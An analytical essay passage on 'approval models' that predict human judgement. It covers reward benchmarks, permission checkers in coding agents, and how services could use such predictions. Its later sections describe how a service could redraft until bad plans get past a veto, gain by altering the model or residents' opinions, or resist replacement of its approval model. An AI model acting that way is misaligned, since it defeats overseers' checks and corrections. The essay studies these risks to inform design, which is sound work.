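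Asking a language model the same question many times doesn't reproduce the spread of human opinion. When Schröder and colleagues asked about someone who pays off debts before buying food for their children, human ratings averaged −0.32 with a standard deviation of 2.34, while GPT-4o-mini's ten answers averaged 3.81 with a standard deviation of 0.06.

Dillion and colleagues asked models directly for the spread of human responses. In one method, the model estimates what share of people would choose each point on the scale. In another, it estimates the average and standard deviation, and the researchers generate a distribution from those two numbers. They tested these methods on the 144 American scenarios and on 38 questions about family and gender from a survey in 32 countries. The survey's latest results came out after the training cutoffs of the two models they used on it, GPT-4.1 and Llama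 3.3. They report that these prompts recovered the range of human responses better than common strategies did.

In the same work, models predicted fairly well how much people's judgments would vary, but their estimates of their own errors were poorly calibrated. This matters for Drexler's rule that a service should ask people when it expects them to care but can't predict their verdict. A service could probably recognize that bookable minibuses will divide the city. It would be less able to recognize a plan on which residents agree with each other but the model predicts their view wrongly, and if it missed the error, it would go ahead without asking.

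### Benchmarks for reward models

Developers have more practice testing reward models, whose scores they use to train other systems. RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, checks whether a reward model gives the better of two answers to a prompt a higher score. Models score about 20 points lower on average on a harder version, introduced in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which uses the harder version to test AI judges, its 1,865 cases cover factual accuracy, focus, mathematics, precise instructions, safety and ties. Except for the ties, each case has one good answer and three bad ones.

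Part of the 20-point drop may come from the extra answers. If its mistakes were independent, a model that picks the better of two answers 90 per cent of the time would pick a good answer over three bad ones 0.9³ of the time, or 73 per cent. The actual drop from this cause would be smaller because the mistakes aren't fully independent. Scoring the good answer too low can produce several at once. A design service has a much harder task because it compares thousands of drafts, and searching among so many will also tend to find the model's mistakes.

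A score on such a benchmark doesn't clearly measure how well a model predicts approval. In a mathematics problem, the better answer is the correct one, even if most people would prefer a wrong answer with a confident explanation. In a case about instructions, the better answer is the one that does what the client asked. A reward model can therefore improve on mathematics problems without getting any better at predicting what people will approve of.

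Researchers have also disagreed about whether benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model will be. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the best reward models of the time, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results in the systems trained on them. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their new benchmark were highly correlated with later performance. The newer benchmark seems to fix the problem for training, but it doesn't test whether a reward model can judge a city's bus plans.

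Ties deserve more attention than they get. *Beyond Rubrics* reasonably leaves them out because its judges have to choose one best answer, and this reduces the set to 1,763 cases. But in the bus example, many of the 4,000 drafts would be about equally acceptable, and a model that ranked some of these above others would steer the council for no reason.

### Evaluators who are mistaken

Approval models and reward models both learn from people's judgments, and people can be wrong about what they are judging. Suppose a panel of residents uses an online dashboard to rate the bus service each month. In March, 95 per cent of buses run on time and the panel gives the service 8 out of 10. In April, the operator cancels a fifth of its buses, but the dashboard counts only the buses that ran, so it still shows 95 per cent and the panel still gives an 8. A learning system that has the cancellation records,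 and assumes the panel has seen them too, will conclude that residents don't mind cancelled buses.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose that developers model what evaluators believe and use that model to interpret their feedback. In a simplified form, the rating that people give after seeing some evidence is

rating(evidence) = Σ belief(outcome | evidence) × value(outcome)

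Here belief(outcome | evidence) is the probability evaluators assign to an outcome after seeing the evidence, and value(outcome) is how much they would like that outcome if they knew it had happened. A system that models the panel's beliefs avoids the false conclusion because it treats the April rating as the value of a month without cancellations, while ordinary training treats it as the value of a month with them.

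The model still doesn't learn what residents think of cancellations. Unless some ratings come from people who believed that buses had been cancelled, any value for cancellations fits the data. Lang and Forré analyse when this kind of ambiguity remains. They also relax the requirement that developers know evaluators' beliefs exactly, since developers won't. As a preliminary proposal, they suggest that the internal representations of a large general-purpose model, adapted to imitate the evaluators, could stand in for those beliefs.

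Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a closely related problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault that people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The system's internal predictions might register the theft, so its developers train it to answer whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where they know the answer themselves. In all those cases, a system that reports what happened gives the same answers as one that reports what a person watching the camera would believe, so both would do equally well in training. Their answers differ only when the picture fools people.

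An approval model is supposed to predict what people would think, so its developers want the second behaviour. The problem then lies with the service that describes the plan. If that service reports that every home has a bus stop but omits that only two buses run each day, the approval model will correctly predict that residents like the description. Testing the approval model separately, as Drexler suggests, would not reveal that the description is misleading.

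### Tested and untested targets

Current models are good at predicting Americans' average first reaction to a short, clearly worded description of everyday conduct. They also give a useful estimate of how much people will disagree. The tests give less reason to trust the exact value of a predicted rating, predictions about groups that rarely appear in the training data, or a model's estimate of its own reliability.

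Much of what the city council would want a model to predict has not been tested in a comparable way. None of these studies compared predictions with the views of the people a particular plan would burden, with opinions after long deliberation, or with what people thought once they had lived with the result. None used plans with dozens of connected parts. The gap seems to extend beyond these studies. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and found that the papers mostly check whether a model matches human judgements on carefully curated scenarios.

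A test on old planning disputes could fill part of the gap if it also covered later opinion. Researchers could compare a model's predictions about a bus network introduced ten years ago with surveys taken at the time and five years later. They would have to choose disputes that were little discussed online, since a model trained on local news coverage might reproduce the reported result instead of predicting it.

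## How can another service use a prediction of approval?

A consulting service can use a prediction of approval in at least six ways. It can use the prediction to decide when to ask a person, attach it to a draft as a warning, rule out drafts that score too low, rank drafts for a person to choose from, or search for the draft with the highest score. Developers can also use the scores to train the service before it has any clients. The table applies these uses to the city's bus network, for which the design service has found 4,000 drafts that meet the council's conditions.

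| Use | What the approval model receives | Rule | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for asking | A step the service is considering | Ask when predicted approval is neither very high nor very low | A person in doubtful cases, the service in the rest |
| Warning | A finished draft | Attach a note when people would probably object | The person who reads the draft |
| Veto | A finished draft | Discard it if it scores below a threshold | The model, with a threshold that somebody set |
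| Ranking | All the finished drafts | Show the ten with the highest scores | A person, among those ten |
| Objective of a search | Each draft as the service makes it | Keep changing the draft while its score rises | The model |
| Reward in training | The service's attempts at practice tasks | Make behaviour that scores well more common | The model, before any client makes a request |

The table lists the uses from the weakest selection to the strongest. A trigger and a warning remove no drafts, a fairly strict veto might remove a fifth of them, and a ranking that shows ten of 4,000 drafts removes the rest. A search may score millions of drafts and keep one, and training affects every draft the service makes afterwards. The order is only rough, because a veto that passes just ten drafts selects as strongly as the ranking does. The more strongly a service selects for high scores, the more it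 also selects for drafts that the model scores too highly, so a model that is good enough to trigger questions may be a poor target for a search.

### When to ask a person

Decision theory turns Drexler's suggestion about when to seek advice into a rule with four numbers. Suppose the design service is considering moving a bus stop from the door of a health center to a side street. The council would approve with probability p. Moving the stop gains B if the council wants the change and loses L if it doesn't, and asking costs c in councillors' time. If councillors always answer correctly and the service follows the answer, the average results are:

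proceed: pB − (1 − p)L

ask: pB − c

leave the stop alone: 0

Asking is better than proceeding when c is less than (1 − p)L, or equivalently when p is below 1 − c/L. It is better than leaving the stop alone when pB exceeds c. For example, if c is 1, L is 100 and B is 20, the service should ask whenever p is between 0.05 and 0.99. At a p of 0.9, proceeding is worth 8 on average and asking is worth 17.

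The range is wide because the cost of asking is small compared with the cost of a mistake. If asking cost 10, the range would shrink to between 0.5 and 0.9. Above a cost of about 16.7, the service should never ask, and should move the stop only if p is above 0.83. The gain B doesn't affect the upper limit, because the service gets B whether or not it asks first, so a more valuable change doesn't justify skipping the question.

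*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz) describes an early program that chose its actions this way. LookOut, built at Microsoft Research in the late 1990s, read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, and if it was in between, LookOut asked the user. Users could set the two thresholds themselves, or state how good or bad each outcome would be and let the program calculate the thresholds.

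The rule fails if p is wrong. Suppose an overconfident model predicts approval with probability 0.995 for each of 1,000 changes, of which the council would actually approve 900. The service proceeds with all of them, because 0.995 is above 0.99. The predictions imply five unwanted changes, but the service makes a hundred. The average change is worth 8, whereas asking would have made it worth 17. Overconfidence also does harm when p is low. If the model gives 0.02 to changes that have a 0.2 chance of approval, the service drops them without asking and loses an average of 3 on each, and nobody complains because nobody saw the proposals. An underconfident model does less harm here, since a needless question reduces the value by only 1.

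Overconfidence is also hard to detect when accuracy is high. A hundred test cases would hardly distinguish a model that is right 99.5 per cent of the time from one that is right 98 per cent of the time, yet the service should act on the first model's predictions and ask when using the second. Dillion and colleagues found that language models estimate their own errors poorly, so a city shouldn't rely on a model's own estimates without checking them. One remedy is for the service to ask about a few randomly chosen cases in which it would otherwise simply act.

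People can also give wrong answers. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) considers a robot that has failed at a task and can either make the repair that its own diagnosis suggests or ask a person first. The person's answer is right 80 per cent of the time, uninformative 15 per cent and wrong 5 per cent. A repair carries a penalty of 1, a wrong diagnosis adds 10, and a question adds 3. If the robot's diagnoses are right 40 per cent of the time, the average penalty is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking. If they are right 80 per cent of the time, it is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking. The robot should ask if its diagnoses are right less than 59 per cent of the time. This threshold rises to 82 per cent when the penalty for a question is 1 and falls to 24 per cent when it is 6.

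A single threshold for every decision is too crude when some mistakes are much worse than others. In *CATWAY* (2026), a robot can carry out a request, ask about it or refuse it, and each mistake has a penalty. Under these penalties, the robot still goes ahead when there is a 15 per cent chance that the request is ambiguous, if that is the only doubt, but a 6 per cent chance that the request is unsafe is enough to stop it. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) argues more generally that a fixed probability threshold isn't guaranteed to be the best rule. It adds that a question has no value as information if no answer would change what the system believes, is allowed to do or does next.

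In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents weigh the expected benefit of each question against the effort the user would need to answer it. They tested this on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned thresholds for each task. A bus service that worked this way would need an estimate of L for each change, and an approval model that predicts how strongly people would object could supply part of it.

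### A warning on a draft

A service can leave a draft as it is and attach a warning, such as "most residents of the outlying estate would object, because their last bus would leave at 6.40". The committee then sees the warning before it decides. If it knows that the council will demolish the estate next spring, it can safely ignore the warning. A warning that gives a reason is more useful than a score alone, because councillors can check the reason against the draft.

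Councillors may stop reading the model's warnings if they notice that most are false. This could happen if developers make the model very sensitive, which they may do because a false alarm takes only a moment of attention. Suppose 5 per cent of drafts are bad, and the model flags 80 per cent of the bad ones and 10 per cent of the others. Of 1,000 drafts, it flags 40 bad ones and 95 good ones, so about 70 per cent of the warnings are false.

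There is evidence of this kind of inattention among users of coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Many of these agents ask permission before each command that could do damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests.

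The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than people working on their own projects. But the decline within a session is a problem for both warnings and questions. The asking rule, where c is the cost of one question and L is the loss from one mistake, treats each question as independent of the others. If every question makes people read the next one less carefully, a service that asks whenever p is below 0.99 will eventually get worthless answers.

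Claude Code's users refuse 3 per cent of requests to run a single command but 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval. Plans may contain more to dislike, but it also seems likely that people examine a few large decisions more carefully than hundreds of small ones. If so, a city should put its warnings on whole drafts and issue only a few.

### A veto below a threshold

With a veto, the service discards every draft that scores below a threshold. Suppose 10 per cent of the 4,000 drafts are bad, meaning residents would reject them if they understood them. The model passes 2 per cent of the bad drafts and 90 per cent of the good ones. That leaves 8 bad drafts and 3,240 good ones, so about 0.25 per cent of the accepted drafts are bad, down from 10 per cent. The veto also discards 360 good drafts, possibly including the one the council would have liked best.

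This calculation assumes that the veto doesn't affect how the service writes its drafts. A service that redrafts after each refusal may restore the evening buses, which is what the council would want. But it may instead keep the cut and describe it differently, or move the harm to where the model doesn't detect it. If redrafting raises the pass rate for bad drafts from 2 to 50 per cent, 200 of them pass. Bad drafts are then about 5.8 per cent of those accepted, more than twenty times the earlier share, even though the model is as accurate as before on any single draft.

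This can happen even if the service isn't trying to deceive anyone. If each new version of a bad draft has an independent 2 per cent chance of passing, 34 attempts give it about an even chance. A limit of three attempts would keep the pass rate for bad drafts to 5.9 per cent and their share of accepted drafts to about 0.7 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses a draft for a good reason will probably refuse similar ones, which lowers the pass rate, while a service that learns from each refusal will raise it.

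In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues tested a near-veto on agents playing 25 text adventure games from the 1980s. The player types commands and earns points for progress. The games often don't penalise cruelty and sometimes reward it. When experts played for the maximum score, 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned them points were immoral. Annotators spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines of source code, rating immoral acts from 1 to 3 for severity, with theft a 2 and murder a 3.

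The agent learned to estimate how many points each possible command would eventually bring. A separate language model, trained on everyday moral judgements, read the command alone and scored how immoral it was. If the score was above a threshold, the system subtracted 10 from the agent's estimate for that command, which in practice banned it. The researchers used the annotations only to evaluate the results.

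The agent's immorality score per episode fell by 39 per cent, from 3.13 to 1.90, while the share of each game that it completed hardly changed, from 3.68 to 3.64 per cent. The paper's text also gives a reduction of 64 per cent, which its tables don't support. Two games account for about half of the drop, and the score rose in three others. When the researchers used their own annotations in place of the morality model, the score fell to 0.13. Most of the remaining harm therefore came from the morality model's mistakes, which is consistent with its score of only 63.4 per cent on a hard test of moral judgement.

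The hard threshold also helped. When the researchers instead subtracted an amount proportional to the morality model's score, immorality was 2.42 and completion 3.08 per cent, both worse than with the ban. They attribute this to noise, because small errors in the score then affected every choice the agent made. The agent was weak, completing less than 4 per cent of a game. The experiment shows that a separate model can restrain such an agent with little loss in completion, but it does not show how well the ban would work against an agent skilled enough to find ways round it.

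### Permission checkers in coding agents

Some coding agents now use a form of this veto. When an agent asks for approval of every action, users start to click approve by reflex, which *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) calls "approval fatigue". The paper describes an arrangement in which fixed rules block the most dangerous actions, other rules allow the harmless ones, and a person judges the rest. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model makes most of the judgments that would otherwise be left to the person.

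Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for an early version of the checker. The checker wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff. It let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate of such misses could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

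Even if a checker wrongly blocks only a small share of actions, its wrongful blocks can outnumber its correct ones. If one action in a thousand were unwanted, 100,000 actions would include 100 unwanted ones, and the checker would block 83 of them. It would also block about 400 ordinary actions, so more than four out of five refusals would be mistakes. Stopping work at each refusal would be impractical, so the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes to a person. This limits redrafting much as the three-attempt limit does for the bus drafts.

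In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognized that an action was dangerous but wrongly took something the user had said as consent to it. This matters for any approval model. A model trained on court records and advice columns can predict that people generally dislike losing their files, but it needs a separate prediction of whether this user agreed to delete these files, which depends on a few words in one conversation.

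The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations of those actions, because Anthropic feared that a persuasive explanation could lead it to a wrong decision. A bus service could follow the same principle by giving the approval model the timetable itself, so that the model doesn't have to rely on the design service's summary. The model would then need to read the timetable and work out how it would affect a cleaner on the early shift.

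Anthropic has since made the checker the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code. In the study with paid testers, the checker blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the people caught 13.6 per cent. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions in which users approved actions themselves and in 2.4 per cent of those with the checker. That comparison is weaker, because a model graded the sessions and the two groups may have been doing different work. All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. That seems right, since the study compared the checker with tired people rather than careful ones.

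### A ranking for a person to choose from

Ranking drafts requires a different kind of accuracy from vetoing them. Exaggerated scores make a veto discard too many drafts, but they don't harm a ranking because the order of the drafts stays the same. Coarse scores make a ranking less useful because many drafts tie for the top places.

The committee makes the final choice, but the model has already discarded 99.75 per cent of the drafts. Residents often like what they know, so the ten drafts with the highest predicted approval could easily be small variations on the present network. A service could avoid this by sorting the drafts into groups and showing the best of each, such as the cheapest network that people would accept, the fastest one and the one that changes least. Drexler's military commanders wanted this kind of choice.

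The committee could also ask for two drafts picked at random from the other 3,990, without being told which two they are. If councillors liked the random drafts as much as the top ten, the ranking would add nothing. If they preferred the random drafts, something would be wrong with the model, and the committee could not have learned this from the ranking alone.

### The objective of a search

A developer can add predicted approval to the score that the design service tries to raise. For example, the service might rate each draft as

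score = minutes saved + w × predicted approval

where w is a weight that somebody has chosen. Suppose draft A saves the average passenger five minutes and has 70 per cent approval, while draft B saves three minutes and has 85 per cent. Draft B wins if w is more than 2/15, or about 0.13 minutes per percentage point. Whoever set w has decided how much public dislike a minute is worth, possibly years before the council saw either draft. If w is so large that nothing else counts, the design becomes close to Christiano's approval-directed agent.

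Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, tried a weighted combination on a later set of text games, in which actions were labelled for deception, killing, power-seeking and other faults. They used agents trained only to score points and did not change them. At each turn, classifiers predicted which available actions involved a given fault. The researchers then mixed the agent's probabilities for each action with a second set that favoured actions without the fault. The weight ranged from 0, which used only the agent's probabilities, to 1, which used only the second set. They also tested an agent from earlier work that had been penalised for harmful actions during training.

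| Agent | Points (per cent of those available) | Violations (random player = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random player | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 |
| Same agent, weight 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Same agent, weight 1 | 11.9 | 95 |
| Penalty during training | 27.7 | 106 |

At a weight of 0.5, the agent committed as many violations as a random player and scored only a little better. Mixing the probabilities equally has the same effect as letting the classifiers choose about half of the actions, and the classifiers have no information about how to win. The near-ban in the adventure games affected only the commands that the morality model flagged and left the agent's preferences among the others unchanged, which may be why it reduced progress so little.

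Mujtaba and colleagues steered each agent away from one fault at a time, so the totals understate the effect on that fault. With a weight of 1, an agent steered away from killing scored 50 for killing, compared with 162 for the original agent. They present their method as better than the penalty during training, which is true if only violations matter. But the penalized agent kept nearly all its points and committed only slightly more violations than a random player, so a client who wanted the task done would probably prefer it. The advantage of steering at run time is that a client can change the weight without retraining the agent.

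The researchers also applied the same method to the penalized agents to increase violations, and it worked, most strongly for deception, killing and intended harm. A classifier that recognizes harmful actions can be used to find them as well as to avoid them. This gives some support to Drexler's warning that bad actors could use approval modelling for their own ends.

### The reward in training

In the last use, developers train the service on the scores, so the approval model serves as a reward model. It may no longer be running when a client makes a request.

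Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the first well-known demonstration with modern neural networks, though they list a long line of earlier work on the idea. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game player, and said which clip was better. A reward model learned to give each moment a number, so that the totals R₁ and R₂ for two clips predicted people's choices:

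P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If two clips have totals of 2 and 1, the model predicts that people will prefer the first 73 per cent of the time. The system was trained to raise its total, and its new behaviour supplied new clips for people to compare.

With 700 comparisons, the system did nearly as well on eight simulated robot tasks as one trained on the true score. On Atari games, even with 5,500 comparisons, it did well on some but never learned to beat the first level of Qbert. The method was most useful where nobody knew how to write a score. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips.

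People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the systems did. In one driving game, the system trained on four million frames of play with about 1,300 human comparisons, or roughly one for every 3,000 frames. Training on a reward model is attractive because it needs so little human feedback, but this also means that the model alone scores nearly everything the system does.

Christiano and colleagues used a version of the asking rule to decide which clips people should compare. They trained several reward models and sent people the pairs for which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. The researchers called this method a crude approximation and said the choice should ideally depend on the expected value of the information, which the asking rule estimates.

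They also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, which worked poorly because the system moved on to behaviour that the early clips didn't cover. In the table tennis game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. An approval model that learned only from existing records would have a similar problem if developers used it as a reward, because those records describe networks that human planners drew. A service in training would soon produce networks unlike any of them, and developers would have to keep asking people about the new ones.

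In the adventure-game experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues used the same morality model as a reward and as a ban, so the two can be compared directly. The reward took half a point from the agent for each action the model judged immoral. Immorality fell to 2.15, compared with 1.90 under the ban, and the agent completed about as much of each game. When the annotations replaced the morality model, the difference was much larger, with immorality at 1.26 under the reward and 0.13 under the ban. The reward was probably less effective partly because an agent has to do something wrong before it can lose points, and because enough points from the game can make up for the penalty.

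The researchers nevertheless saw an advantage in rewards, which can account for an action's consequences. When they used the morality model to ban actions, its only input was the command. With rewards, a bus-planning service trained in a simulator could lose points for a cut that seemed harmless as described but left forty people without a way home.

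## Does consulting an approval model keep the goal outside the system?

An external goal is one that people set and can change, and that a system follows even when its own model predicts that they want something else. Drexler's design tries to keep goals external by predicting approval in a separate component. If a council asks for a faster bus network, for example, the design service draws one and the approval model only predicts reactions. But if the service keeps whichever draft scores highest, its goal seems to be a high score, regardless of who made the request. Both arguments depend on premises that are true of some designs and not others.

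### The argument that people keep the goal

1. A prediction is not a desire, so adding an approval model adds no goal.
2. The task comes from a person's request.
3. The model's answers only limit how the service does the task.
4. The goal therefore stays with people.

Drexler views a predictive model as a fixed function with no preference about what happens next. In his report for the Future of Humanity Institute, he applies this view to a system that acts, using the example of a car that drives to a destination its passenger chose. A very capable predictor informs the steering by estimating which outcomes people would disapprove of.

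Drexler also argues that a competent system need not be a maximizer with aims of its own, although a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern may seem to imply that it must be. They proved that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximizing the expected value of some numerical function. Drexler replies that these conditions are very easy to meet. A system that never does anything meets them, and so does one that values all outcomes equally. The theorem is therefore almost no help in determining whether a translation system has goals for the wider world.

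Drexler then argues that joining services need not produce one big agent. There is no standard way to combine the goals of several agents, and services can compete for a task or criticize each other's proposals. A client can also consult one service and then its rival, which would be impossible if the two were a single entity. Fixed functions cannot negotiate, so he thinks developers can prevent them from colluding.

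This shows that a combination of services need not have a goal, but a particular combination still might. A thermostat and a boiler together can keep a house at 20 degrees, though neither can do so alone. Similarly, an approval model with no preferences could be part of a system that reliably produces high scores.

The weakest premise is that the approval model only limits how the service does the task. One test is to measure how much each part of the system narrows the options, counting each halving as one bit. If one possible network in a million meets the council's conditions, the request supplies about 20 bits. Using the model to veto a fifth of the 4,000 drafts adds only 0.3 bits, showing only the ten highest-scoring drafts adds 8.6, and picking the highest-scoring one adds 12. In the last case the model accounts for more than a third of the narrowing, so it is hard to argue that the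 model only limits how the task is done.

### The argument that the system pursues the score

1. A system's effective goal is what it selects for.
2. A system that selects by the model's score selects for the score.
3. The score and people's actual approval sometimes differ.
4. The system therefore pursues the proxy.

Selection alone is too broad a test for whether a system has a goal, though it is attractive because it looks at what the system does and ignores what its designers intended. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe but would not change if the pipe were wider. A sieve likewise selects small stones without pursuing them. Whether a system has a goal seems to depend on whether it would behave differently if the same result required different behaviour.

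A system that chooses among options by their predicted approval will, almost by definition, favor options that score high, but how strongly it favors them varies. If predicted approval is one of several factors, a journey-planning service will accept a lower score in exchange for a shorter journey.

The score can clearly differ from people's approval, since the models that Schröder and colleagues tested missed changes of a few words that reversed people's judgements. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models this gap formally. Its agent maximizes a proxy reward because the true one is too complex to write down. Given the true reward, the proxy is assumed to be statistically independent of the environment in which the agent will act. In the bus example, this means that the approval model's errors were not arranged to be harmless in this particular city. The assumption fits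 a model trained entirely on old planning disputes, but it no longer holds if residents correct the model while the service is working on their own network, which is a good reason to let them correct it.

A defender of Drexler's design can reply that a veto does not select for the score in a worrying way, because drafts only have to pass a threshold. If the threshold is 70, drafts that score 71 and 95 both pass. The veto therefore gives the service no incentive to raise a draft's score from 71 to 95, where the approval model's errors might be larger.

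The reply is that a veto with unlimited retries does select. Whether this is right depends on what the service does after a refusal. In the earlier illustration, the veto cut the share of bad drafts from 10 per cent to 0.25 per cent. If the service discards each refused draft and starts again, the share stays at 0.25 per cent however many times it retries. If it instead revises the refused draft until it passes, every bad draft eventually gets through and the share returns to 10 per cent, the same as with no veto. The veto has then selected for changes that get past the model without restoring the missing evening buses.

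### Three questions for the bus service

Neither argument settles the question for every design, but three conditions usually settle it for a particular service. The goal is external when the service follows a person who overrules the model, accepts a new model when developers replace the old one, and would gain nothing by altering the model's answers or people's opinions, even if it could.

A council's attempt to overrule the approval model can fail. Suppose the design service adds 0.2 minutes to a draft's score for each percentage point of predicted approval. The council knows that an outlying estate will be demolished and tells the service to cut the estate's evening buses, which would save the average passenger one minute. The approval model has no information about the demolition and predicts that keeping the buses would raise approval by 30 points, which adds six minutes to the score.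 If the developers have treated the instruction as another term in the score, adding perhaps two minutes, the service keeps the buses, whereas it cuts them if the instruction is a condition that every draft must meet. The approval model is the same in both versions, so a city that wants its instructions followed has to check how the service combines them with the score.

Replacing the approval model is simple if the service uses it for one job at a time, because the next job uses the new model and the service has no reason to resist the change. But suppose a service plans across many jobs and aims for high scores from the current model, which gives its planned network 90. Under a replacement, the service would build a network that the current model rates at 60, so a capable planner has a reason to prevent the replacement. Developers could instead have the service aim for high scores from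 whichever model is installed. It would then have no reason to protect the current model, but it would score highest under a replacement that gives every network 100.

That second version therefore gains by altering the model. So does a service whose drafts can be vetoed, because a looser veto would let faster drafts through. This is harmless if the service can't alter the model, and a design service that only returns drawings has few ways to do so. It becomes serious when the service also writes the leaflets that residents read before they give their opinions.

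| How the service uses the score | If a person overrules the model | If developers replace the model | If it could alter scores or opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning on a finished draft | The person decides | The next draft gets the new model's warning | No gain, unless its own success depends on which draft the council picks |
| Veto | It follows, if the council can lift the veto | The new model judges the next draft | It gains, because faster drafts could pass |
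| Objective of a search | It follows only if instructions rank above the score | It accepts if each job is separate | It gains directly |
| Reward in training | It follows if training taught it to | It behaves as before until developers retrain it | It may have learned to gain |

If a service has been trained on the approval model's scores, replacing that model does not change how the service draws routes, because the old model's judgements have already shaped it. This is true even though developers can make the replacement in an afternoon and the service does not resist it.

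### When predicted approval chooses the task

All these versions start from a request for a better bus network. A council short of time could drop the request and instruct the service to start one project each month, whichever residents would approve of most. In January the options might be to repaint the buses, which 85 per cent of residents would approve, or to strengthen a depot roof that engineers expect to fail within ten years, which only 40 per cent would approve because most have never heard of the problem. The service would repaint the buses, and in February it would again choose a project more popular than the roof.

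Two premises of the argument that people keep the goal no longer hold, because no one requested the repainting and the model's answer did far more than limit how the service carried it out. The council can still cancel the standing instruction, so the goal is external, but only in a limited sense. The instruction doesn't mention buses, so the score is the only test it gives councillors for whether the service has failed.

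Letting the model suggest five projects and having councillors choose one would be much safer, though the roof might never make the list. Asking separately for urgent projects and for popular ones would be better still.

### A causal test for what the service pursues

Kenton and colleagues offer a more exact way to answer such questions. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse stands on slippery ice between two squares, one of which contains cheese. Because of the ice, the mouse ends up where it intended 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, so going right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent, and going left with probability 30 per cent. If an experimenter moves the cheese so it is usually on the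 left, and the mouse can learn this, it starts going left, which is the evidence that it is after the cheese.

By this definition, the bus service is an agent even without an approval model, because it would draw different routes if its simulator showed that passengers walked faster. The test can also show which variable the service is working towards. Kenton and colleagues distinguish variables an agent values in themselves from those it values only for their effects. To tell them apart, the experimenter cuts a variable off from everything it affects and checks whether the agent still responds to changes in it.

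Testers could let every draft pass in the version with a veto, whatever its score, and give the service time to adapt. They could then change how the model scores evening buses. If the drafts stay the same, the score mattered only as a way of getting drafts through. Under the same test, the version that searches for the highest score would change its drafts even though the score no longer affected anything else, so its goal is the score itself. Testers could also leave the model alone and change what residents actually think. Neither version would change its drafts in response, so neither is pursuing residents' approval. A service that treats the score as an obstacle is not obviously safer than one that treats it as a target.

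The answer also depends on whether testers include the process that made the system. A thermostat does not adapt if someone swaps the heater for a cooler, so it is not an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently for a cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. The same holds for most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Once developers freeze the policy, it will not adapt to a change in what its actions do, while the training process would produce a different policy. Drexler's separation of development from use therefore makes the running service less of an agent in this sense than the system the company runs by continually retraining it on residents' reactions.

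In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues work through a case that closely resembles a service consulting an approval model. In a common form of reinforcement learning, an actor chooses actions by following the advice of a critic, which predicts the reward each action will bring. The actor is built to choose actions with high predicted reward, and the critic to predict accurately. Neither is built to change the world, but if an action starts to have a different effect, the critic changes its advice and the actor changes its behaviour, so the pair steers towards reward. A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent wrongly implies that the system has no reason to influence the reward. Christiano privately raised this case in 2019 as a reason to doubt such diagrams. Kenton and colleagues get the right answer by treating the actor as a second agent, or by drawing the pair as a single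 agent.

An approval model that developers regularly retrain on people's reactions acts as the critic in an actor-critic system, and a service that searches for high scores acts as the actor. This combination is a strong counterexample to the idea that harmless parts make a harmless whole. It is less like an actor-critic system if the approval model is frozen, because the model's predictions would not change when people's reactions did.

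Another of their cases concerns systems that recommend content. Earlier researchers had proposed that such a system maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would have no incentive to change them. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on how the model was trained. If the model learned from past users' clicks, it also learned how content changed their opinions, and the system adapts to those changes. Two designs with the same diagram can therefore have different incentives. A city buying an approval model should ask what data it learned from as well as how the service uses it.

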